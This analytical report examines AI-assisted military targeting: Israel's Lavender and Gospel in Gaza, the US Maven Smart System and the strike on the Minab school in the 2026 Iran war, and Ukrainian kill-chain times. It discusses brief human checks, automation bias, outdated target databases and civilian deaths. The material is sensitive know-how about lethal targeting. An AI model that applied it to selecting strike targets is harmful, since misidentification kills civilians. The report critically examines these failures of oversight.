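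Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house of ten people counted as five. The method can be right on average but wrong for almost every house, because families tend to leave or stay together, and displaced relatives may move in with those who stay. One source said his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside. The sources said the army had watched houses to check such estimates in earlier operations, but skipped this step in this war to save time.

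Three of the officers said the army mostly used unguided bombs on junior targets because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. One said this protected some men who lived in high-rise buildings, because the army would have needed a more precise bomb to kill them. In a building with only a few floors, it could use an unguided bomb and destroy the whole building.

Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. In the case that persuaded one officer to talk to +972 Magazine, the army had located a man at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he and his family had moved to another house, but two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target wasn't there. One source said staff sometimes checked the location again, but at other times assumed that a man who had been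 there in the last few hours was still there. A Ukrainian strike crew has to find the target again before it attacks, whereas a house can be bombed without anyone seeing the man.

After earlier assassinations, Israeli intelligence had listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the target was dead and how many others had died with him. The officers said that the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. The air force reported only whether the building had blown up. Dropping the check also deprived the army of its best way to notice that the 90 percent figure no longer held, or that men were often not at home.

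### Gospel recommends buildings

Gospel and Lavender are separate programs, though public discussion often treats them as one. According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute's yearbook, Gospel helps profile fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps profile people. In Elliott's illustration of how Gospel might work, satellite images, phone data and informants' reports about one militant repeatedly point to the same address, and the software flags it for the analyst. The address may be a weapons store, but in Gaza it could very well be the militant's family home.

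The best-known figures for Gospel come from Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until January 2023. In an interview quoted by Just Security, he said the machine generated 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously, and that Israel attacked half of them. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, give a much lower total of 200 targets for the same operation. At 100 a day, Gospel would have reached 200 in the first two days of the eleven-day operation. Kochavi may have been describing its busiest days, or the two sources may be counting different things. It is also unclear from his remark whether people rejected the other half of the targets or did not get to them.

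When the Israeli army's stock of prepared targets ran low in the war that began in 2023, it used Gospel to quickly produce hundreds more and keep bombing, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023. The military said that it used AI to select many of these targets in real time and that Gospel reduced civilian casualties. A former intelligence officer called the program "a mass assassination factory", according to earlier +972 reporting quoted by The Conversation.

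The 20-second check and the 90 percent sample concern Lavender, and nobody has published comparable testimony about how long officers spent on Gospel's recommendations. Mimran and Dahan relay the army's assurance that Gospel gives analysts the information behind each recommendation in a form they can understand. That information makes an independent check possible, but an analyst still needs time to read it.

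### The Israeli military's reply

In *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as simply a cross-referencing database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives.

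In its reply, the IDF also disputes the account of the strikes. It says its procedures require officers to weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, using a variety of intelligence, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It says unguided bombs are standard weapons that trained pilots release at a calculated point to achieve high precision, and that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It blames Hamas for operating from homes, hospitals and schools, and rejects outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

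*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes three human decisions. An intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Gospel suggests buildings for the analyst to study. Analysts may not rely on someone's presence in Lavender as the only evidence that he is a lawful target. The army argues that both tools reduce mistakes by making relevant information easier to find.

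### Later review in the target room

Mimran and Dahan offer the most detailed defence from outside the army. They call the reported 20-second check alarming if true, but place it very early in a longer process. They say the proposed target then goes to the target room, where lawyers, senior intelligence officers, operational advisers and engineers check the facts as well as the law.

The testimony allows for a later step. B. said that permission to bomb remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage", and both he and another of the officers, A., had served in target operation rooms. They describe comparing expected civilian deaths there with a limit the army had already set. They do not describe anyone checking again whether the man was a militant, so the existence of a target room does not show that anyone reviewed the identification.

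Mimran and Dahan believe it did, but they rely on the army's formal position and offer no account from anyone who was in the room in October 2023. They also end by urging that a separate approval and a target-room review always take place, "without exceptions", which suggests they could not be sure this already happened. Even a careful lawyer would have struggled to catch a misidentification if the file contained little more than Lavender's output and a note that the voice was male.

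The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* notes that experts had reached different interpretations because the army had not disclosed how long its reviews took.

### Which claims conflict

Much of the army's reply describes what its rules require, and that description can be true even if an analyst breaks a rule. Elliott's suggestion that the army described the design and the officers described the practice fits this part of the dispute well. It doesn't explain the officers' claims that the army itself approved the use of the lists and that checking for a male voice was the protocol. If they are right, someone with authority set aside the standing procedure for junior targets. The army's statement could then be accurate about its written rules but misleading about the orders in force at the time.

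The army and the officers disagree about what Lavender does. The army describes a database that cross-references files, which need not rate anyone. But Colonel Yoav's lecture described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and he said that Israel had used it in May 2021. The Washington Post also reports that Lavender gives people a percentage score. The army's denial could still be true if the lecture concerned another program, or one that the army had since stopped using, and +972 does not establish that Colonel Yoav referred to Lavender by name. The officers' version is still more likely, because Colonel Yoav, one of the army's own commanders, described software of this kind before the dispute began, when he had no reason to make it sound like an ordinary database.

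The accounts also conflict over civilian deaths. The army says it weighs each strike individually, while the officers say it applied fixed limits to all junior militants. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* supports the officers' claim that limits existed. It reports that from November 2023 Israel halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranked militant who posed no imminent threat. The army might answer that this number was a ceiling and that officers still judged each strike below it, but A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

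Differences in dates may explain some apparent conflicts, but the officers do not entirely agree on the dates. The sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another source said that the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. E. may have been counting from the approval, or may have seen only one unit's work. The period when officers relied on the male-voice check to decide who could be bombed may therefore have lasted days or many weeks, so it is very hard to estimate how many people died because of the check.

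RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems. Its author first argued that Gospel played a limited part in targeting. After the reports on Lavender, he found that the evidence suggested more concern with speed than with accuracy.

### What changed, and what emerged in 2025 and 2026

By April 2024, +972's sources said, the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for attacks on homes. They cited American pressure, the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the destruction of most of the homes to which the software had linked people. Nobody has reported that the army replaced the male-voice check with a fuller one. The tighter rules that The New York Times describes concern civilian deaths, not proof that the target is a militant.

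The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes profiles with photographs, videos, phone numbers and social media data, and the use of facial recognition and gait analysis. If officers had such material in 2023, a lack of data does not explain why their check was brief.

In Ynet's *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*, Israeli strike planners described a much more careful process. They said they work with legal advisers and with engineers who estimate whether a building will collapse and adjust the explosive weight accordingly. One planner said that even the sleeping wife of a Hamas operative counts in the estimate of civilian harm. He said that in 2025 the army killed the Hamas leader Mohammed Sinwar by striking a room beside a working emergency department, and he doubted that it could have done this at the start of the war. The planners' account supports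 Mimran and Dahan's description of the target room, at least for senior targets. It is weak evidence about strikes on junior men in 2023, on whom the officers said the army did not want to spend time or expensive bombs.

The largest new body of testimony is *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. The Guardian produced the film, which draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). It is unclear whether the 24 include any of the original six. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional, a stronger conclusion than that of the 2024 investigation.

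Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, replies that the film misrepresents a system designed to reduce casualties, and he doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That doubt has less force against B.'s 2024 testimony about 20 seconds and a male voice, because he was describing his own work. An intelligence officer is a less reliable witness to why the legal department approved a limit or what a commander considered before giving the final order.

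Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Recording a name, a human approval and a civilian estimate for every house could have that effect, whatever the system's designers intended. But the officers' testimony about superiors demanding more targets also fits a simpler explanation, that the army wanted to strike quickly and relaxed any check that slowed it down.

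The IDF has not changed its formal position. In the journal *JUSTICE* in 2026, Mimran again made the case for later review by legal advisers. The IDF last updated its long statement on 19 October 2026, several weeks after the film's premiere. In the updated text, it still describes an analyst, an authorised intelligence officer and a commander, and still insists that neither program selects targets. The statement gives no review times or rejection rates and does not address the reported sample check.

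## Maven in the Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

Lavender and Gospel propose targets, and Israeli staff then use other tools to plan the strikes. The US military's Maven Smart System puts almost the whole kill chain on one screen, from the first sensor reading to the strike order. American forces used it from the first day of the war with Iran, 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles hit a primary school in Minab that American databases still listed as a military site.

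### From sensor data to a strike order

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, builds software that recognises objects in images. Staff use the Maven Smart System platform to combine the software's results with other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs the workflow from official demonstrations, press reports, a recent book and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds most of the platform.

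Maven first takes in data from many sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 of them in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which analysts once had to consult on separate systems, sometimes from printouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a similar list when he described Maven's use in Iran in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

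Image-recognition software then searches live drone and satellite feeds. When it finds a possible target, it draws a yellow box around the object and labels it. An analyst has to confirm or reject the label, and CSIS describes this step as quick and straightforward.

The analyst's check of Maven's labels is important because the labels are often wrong. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. If 60 percent was the share of labels that were right, an analyst who accepted every label would have forwarded about four wrong ones in ten. The software has probably improved since then.

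Once a target has a valid label, the user can ask which forces could strike it. Maven ranks the options by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Stanley said that in Iran, Maven also proposed how the unit should attack and which munitions it should use. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through any available sensors. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, and staff moved each detection between them by hand.

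Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make this final decision, but his assurance doesn't cover what the commander has to look at before approving a strike.

Maven also uses a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is probably the output of the whole platform rather than of Claude alone. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that Claude has the more modest job of scanning and summarising relevant documents, and that language models are not yet capable of making targeting decisions.

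CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that does the collecting could leave them much more time to examine each target. But a command can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and CSIS's evidence covers speed and volume, not how often the analysts were right.

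### New detections and old target lists

A yellow box on a live feed marks something the software has just found, such as a launcher on a road. The main risk there is that the analyst misreads the picture. The software can also draw attention to something people would otherwise have left alone. It did so in Syria in 2019, when a helicopter attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected and people had missed (Shabibi, 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*).

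Albergotti's sources said AI mostly helps the military to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites, such as bases and headquarters, usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades from satellite photographs and other intelligence. Central Command maintains its own list, which military lawyers review. Someone has already classified each entry on that list, perhaps years ago, so an officer who opens it in Maven may have no new label to check. The danger is that the existing classification is out of date.

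The databases behind the lists are old. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes MIDB, a central target database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on staff typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

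In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't show how it calculated this. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 3,000 targets in the first days. That total covers an unspecified number of days, so it doesn't show whether the opening pace continued.

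Neither source breaks the totals down by type of target. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites, because planners could prepare those before the war. If so, the age of the records mattered more that day than the accuracy of the image software, and staff had many records to check at once because there were so many strikes.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school occupied a building that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. In 2022, new walls cut off a neighbouring medical clinic from the buildings around it.

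An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note did not reach the commanders who later used the database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

Others besides the analyst could have known about the school. Albergotti, citing Reuters, reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

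Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The entrances and the play area were already there by then, and one analyst noticed a change that year. A reviewer who carefully compared those pictures with earlier ones might therefore have noticed it too. Albergotti's sources said that without such a comparison, someone with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

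Nobody routinely made this comparison for every site, which is understandable given the volume of imagery. In 2022 a commercial satellite company told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. But the target list covers far less than the world's satellite archive, and a force has a stronger reason to look again at a building it is preparing to bomb.

Reviewers had chances to check targets shortly before the war. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would normally go over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles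 Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether it carried out this check.

The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 percent, according to sources in a September Bloomberg investigation summarised by Калинин (2026) in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language article for the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it examined the Minab site before the strike.

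Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the ground next to it. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) describes families racing to the school to bring their children to safety when the attack came.

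All the checks mentioned in these accounts relied on stored records and images. None would have given anyone the chance to see that the live picture did not match and turn back, as the Nemesis crew could at the mansion.

### How many people died

The later counts mostly agree. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that tracks civilian harm, also reports at least 157 killed and at least 95 wounded, though the two counts may draw on some of the same local records. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156. The prosecutor's breakdown of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155.

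Most of the higher death tolls were reported earlier. In March, Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people had died, and in May Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a figure of about 180. A separate UN communication in July mentioned at least 168 deaths, but presented this as information received, not a final count.

### The unpublished investigation

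An American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the agency's reconstruction of the attack in July. By 11 March, Turse (2026) had reported in *Pentagon Report* that a "targeting error" caused the strike. The government has been much less direct in public. In May, Cooper told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". As of late September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

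Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged at a briefing in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Military use can make a school a lawful target, but Hegseth's general allegation is not evidence about the Minab school. Experts told The Washington Post that the school's location beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, or even inside it, did not make it a lawful target either.

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. On 19 May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay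 publication until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the report nor announced a publication date, and the report appears to have remained unpublished since the elections.

In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires, and Washington did not reply to the mission's requests for information. Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. Lotz and Shalev report an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

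Minab also shows why it matters how states interpret "feasible". On Austria's narrower reading, the commander may have had only an entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility to consider. Belgium's broader reading would include the business listings, and it would be very hard to exclude a note that the force's own intelligence staff had written seven years earlier.

### Whether people or software caused the error

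In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, rejected the common early speculation that AI had picked the school. They blamed the people who build target lists, saying analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The site would have been a deliberate target, which people select in advance, not one that software had just found.

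The argument about where the error began is strong. An American analyst noticed a change at the site in 2019, years before Maven recommended it, but nobody corrected the database entry. No published account suggests that image software labelled the playground a barracks. But Albergotti's sources were largely describing how the United States normally selects targets, and he could not establish which of the usual checks took place for this one.

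People involved in the Pentagon's internal review described incorrect intelligence and outdated images to Bloomberg for its September investigation. They added that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that some had expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, a reviewer may have seen no warning about the site and assumed that its entry was up to date. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

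Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first point is fair as far as the database goes, because the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees MIDB. But it doesn't explain why staff expected Maven to find such flaws. Neither Калинин nor EconoTimes describes what a user saw on opening the Minab entry, such as whether the screen showed when someone had last confirmed it. If the entry showed no date, staff would have been much more likely to trust it wrongly, and the design of the screen would be partly to blame.

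The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources mainly explain how the error got into the target list, and Bloomberg's help explain why nobody caught it before the strike. People failed to update the record, and the software then helped put it into an attack plan while some users assumed the software was checking it. EconoTimes reports that work on proposed target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, which would have left less opportunity to question an entry.

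Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can process far more information than people and even an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Software that searched public sources for each site might well have found the school, but Maven evidently did not do this for Minab in February. The staff who expected Maven to detect stale data made much the same assumption as Albergotti about what AI would catch.

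Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a dying career field that withered while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. A command with so few specialists would be tempted to rely on software for their work. His account makes it harder to blame individual reviewers, who may have had a very long list of targets and little training in how to review it.

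Saying that a human makes the final decision settles almost none of this. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, although he offered this as his own assessment. A commander who approved the strike based on the database entry would have believed the target was a Revolutionary Guard facility. That commander could have stopped the strike, but would have had no reason to unless someone pointed out that the entry was wrong.

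### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more intelligence from public sources to show civilian activity around a site. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

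Whether this check is independent depends mostly on the source of the new evidence. If Maven rereads the same database, it can find contradictions and old dates, but not an error that all the records share. Public sources are more useful because an Iranian business listing doesn't depend on what an American analyst wrote about the building. A comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times, would have had a good chance of catching the Minab error.

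It would work less well for places with few public records. A family sheltering in a disused depot will not appear in a directory, and a school that opened last month may not be on a map yet. Iran has also imposed a nationwide internet shutdown, which would reduce the amount of recent public information. An analyst should therefore treat a warning as a strong reason to stop and look again, and the absence of one as weak evidence that the site is military.

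That may be hard in practice, because the same platform now recommends targets and checks them. Even before the changes, some staff trusted Maven to catch stale data, and they have more reason to trust it now. If they respond by looking less carefully themselves, the automatic check will improve but the human one will weaken. The changes would still be worthwhile for errors like the one at Minab, which human reviewers missed anyway, but they could make other errors more likely.

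Another weakness is that Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a school, someone must still enter that finding in them. The 2019 analyst also found the change and recorded it, but the warning went no further because the tool had no connection to the target database. The Yeshiva World's account does not explain who has to act on a Maven warning, or whether a strike must wait until they do.

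A specialist outside the targeting staff, with separate evidence and the power to delay a strike, would be a more independent check. Central Command's civilian-harm team could have done some of this work, but the reported changes do not include rebuilding it. The stricter review before a strike could also help if it requires someone to look at a recent image of every site, which would in effect make the optional vetting compulsory. Central Command could test the changes by running the revised system on the target list as it stood on 27 February and counting how many other outdated entries it flags.

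## How much time and how many people each target gets

Press reports often compare the speed of targeting chains using figures that measure four different things: review time, kill-chain time, machine detection time, and total time under observation. Machine detection time is how long software takes to flag an object. Total time under observation covers all the periods when a person or sensor had the target in view, including any before someone proposed attacking it.

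A single strike can be described by four different times. Suppose software flags a howitzer in two seconds, an officer takes half a minute to decide that it is real, and the first shells land four minutes after the report. Drone crews may also have followed the gun for two days. A headline could accurately use any of these times, but only the half-minute is the time someone spent judging the target.

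The shortest published time is 2.2 seconds, which Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported in October 2025 for software in Delta. This is a machine detection time. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that AI has cut target decisions from hours or days to seconds, but it doesn't separate machine detection time from the time people take to decide.

### Why a short kill chain can include a long look

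A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented this as the time for a drone strike, but the officer was describing artillery fire. The FPV team near Kupiansk needed about four minutes for the flight alone.

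Yurii Myronenko, the deputy defence minister for innovation, described a much bigger change. Before Delta, he said, up to 72 hours could pass between detecting a target and relaying the data for a strike. The Lowdown Blog (2025), reposting a Business Insider article, reports that the cycle now takes around two minutes. Those two minutes seem to end when the strike unit receives the data, before anyone loads or fires, so the figure is compatible with three to five minutes for artillery.

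The two starting points are harder to reconcile, because 72 hours is more than 200 times as long as 20 minutes. The two figures probably refer to different kinds of target. Twenty minutes is plausible for a spotter calling a nearby battery, and 72 hours for a report that passes through several headquarters. A Ukrainian fighter quoted in NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives* said targets from human sources go through at least two days of centralised review.

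Most of the time saved seems to come from faster hand-offs. The army's 8th Corps uses a Delta module called Target Hub, which lists the units able to hit a target as soon as a scout enters it. According to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026), nobody has to write a target report and pass it up the chain of command any more. If a spotter looked at the target for two of the old 20 minutes and still looks for two of the new four, the kill chain has become 80 percent shorter without reducing the time spent looking.

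Several people can also check a target within a few minutes. Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision* describes a thermal camera finding a vehicle camouflaged under trees. Within minutes, analysts review the live video and compare it with other intelligence, then an officer reviews the target and sends an attack drone. The shorter chain makes their judgement more reliable in one respect, because the target has less time to move, but it also limits second opinions. If shells land four minutes after a sighting, an analyst who needs ten minutes to check it against other reports cannot finish in time.

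Observation may start long before the kill chain. In a case reported by the Wall Street Journal in June 2026, a Ukrainian unit found a building hidden by dense trees. Its reconnaissance drone could not see enough, but satellite images showed armoured vehicles nearby. The soldiers watched for three days before concluding that Russian officers were planning operations there, and then they struck, according to The Public's *Ukraine is using real-time satellite imagery to speed up drone strikes*. NDTV, summarising the same report, stresses that such imagery cut the time to locate and strike targets by almost 90 percent, which can be consistent with a three-day watch in this case.

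A long kill chain doesn't guarantee that anyone watches the target for long either. In the Gaza case in which the army located a man at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m., nobody noticed in those seven hours that he had left.

| Clock | Chain | Published figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine detection | Ukraine | 2.2 seconds per item, on average | Euromaidan Press, October 2025 |
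| Machine detection | Gaza | Unknown | |
| Machine detection | Iran war | Unknown | |
| Review | Ukraine | Unknown | |
| Review | Gaza | About 20 seconds per name, by one officer's account | +972 Magazine, April 2024 |
| Review | Iran war | Unknown | |
| Kill chain | Ukraine, artillery | 3 to 5 minutes, down from at least 20 | Méheut and Konovalova, August 2026 |
| Kill chain | Ukraine, possibly only until units receive the data | About 2 minutes, down from up to 72 hours | The Lowdown Blog, November 2025 |
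| Kill chain | Gaza | No general figure; 7 hours from location to bombing in one case | +972 Magazine, April 2024 |
| Kill chain | Iran war | Unknown | |
| Total observation | Ukraine | No general figure; 3 days for one building | The Public, June 2026 |
| Total observation | Gaza | Unknown | |
| Total observation | Iran war | Unknown | |

The only review time in these figures is the Israeli one, 20 seconds, so they don't show whether a Ukrainian officer looks at an alert for longer.

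### A hit every ten seconds

Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, according to Averre. That is about 8,300 a day, or one every ten seconds, compared with one about every 25 seconds in January. Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026) reports, using defence ministry figures, that the total for the year had passed two million by 19 November.

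The work is spread over many crews, so no single person has to judge a target every ten seconds. The ministry doesn't give the number of crews, but even 1,000 would each average only about eight hits a day, or one every three hours. There are probably more, since Méheut and Konovalova describe thousands of drones flying around the clock. A crew may still have only seconds for its last look, but because of the battery, the trees or a soldier shooting back rather than a queue of other targets.

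Only a minority of the hits were on people. Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* (2026) gives more than 41,000 verified hits on Russian soldiers in October, or about one every 65 seconds. Nearly 24,000 were fatal. If the ministry's monthly total includes the 41,000 hits, they make up about 16 percent of it.

Many other targets were Russian drones. Ukrainian units hit 408,000 of them between January and 22 October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Ukrainian drones did not bring down all of these, because mobile fire groups and army aviation also shoot down long-range Shaheds. But units that operate unmanned systems had brought down more than 320,000 by September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized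 more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). If these count towards the two million, they make up about a fifth of it. A crew can mistake a Ukrainian drone for a Russian one, but neither has a civilian aboard.

The totals also count impacts, so a tank that three drones hit may appear three times, and they leave out attacks that crews abandoned. Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026) reports that units logged more than 1.8 million mission results in September, covering both drones and artillery. That is about seven missions for each drone hit in October. The other six include misses, failed flights and probably some missions that crews abandoned after a second look. A count of missions abandoned over doubts about the target would be the best available measure of how often Ukrainian crews refuse a strike, but the ministry's published totals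 don't include one.

In Ukraine, a small group does handle a large volume of hits after the strikes, when specialists at Brave1 verify the videos. The size of that group is not public. If 100 reviewers had each worked eight hours every day in October, they would have had just under six minutes for each hit. Twenty reviewers would have had about 70 seconds to watch at least two videos per hit. Rushing this review is much less dangerous than rushing a check before a strike, because a mistake gives a unit points it hasn't earned but does not expose anyone to attack.

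### Twenty seconds a name

Lavender's list held 37,000 names at its longest. Reviewing all of them at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten officers could do it in less than three eight-hour days, so an army at war could easily have spent much longer on each name.

B., the officer who gave the 20-second figure, said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds per check, 50 targets would have taken him about 17 minutes a day, and 100 would have taken about 33. Spreading 50 targets over an eight-hour shift would allow nearly ten minutes for each, which is enough to open the raw intelligence and look for signs that a phone had changed hands.

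How much more checking the army could have afforded depends on its depth:

- Ten minutes for each of the 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, or 39 days' work for 20 officers.
- An hour each would occupy 100 officers for about 46 days.
- A full working day each, which may be closer to what a senior commander's file needed before the war, would occupy those 100 officers for just over a year.

The number of men on the list therefore largely explains why the army did not build a proper case against each one, but it doesn't explain why each check took only 20 seconds. B. presumably had other duties, such as choosing houses and weapons, but the checks took 17 minutes in total, which left him more than seven and a half hours for those duties.

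Policy is the better explanation, given the army's sweeping approval of the lists. On days when B.'s unit ran out of names, it had time to recheck those it had already approved, but superiors demanded more names instead.

Senior officers wanted speed, and an analyst under that pressure may have felt he had no time. But those officers had also created much of the volume of targets, by extending the target category to junior militants and by choosing where to set the threshold. Approval logs could show how much the workload mattered. If it determined how long officers spent on each name, they should have spent longer on quiet days.

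### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Review time per target can't be calculated from this rate alone, because it also depends on how many people shared the work and when they started.

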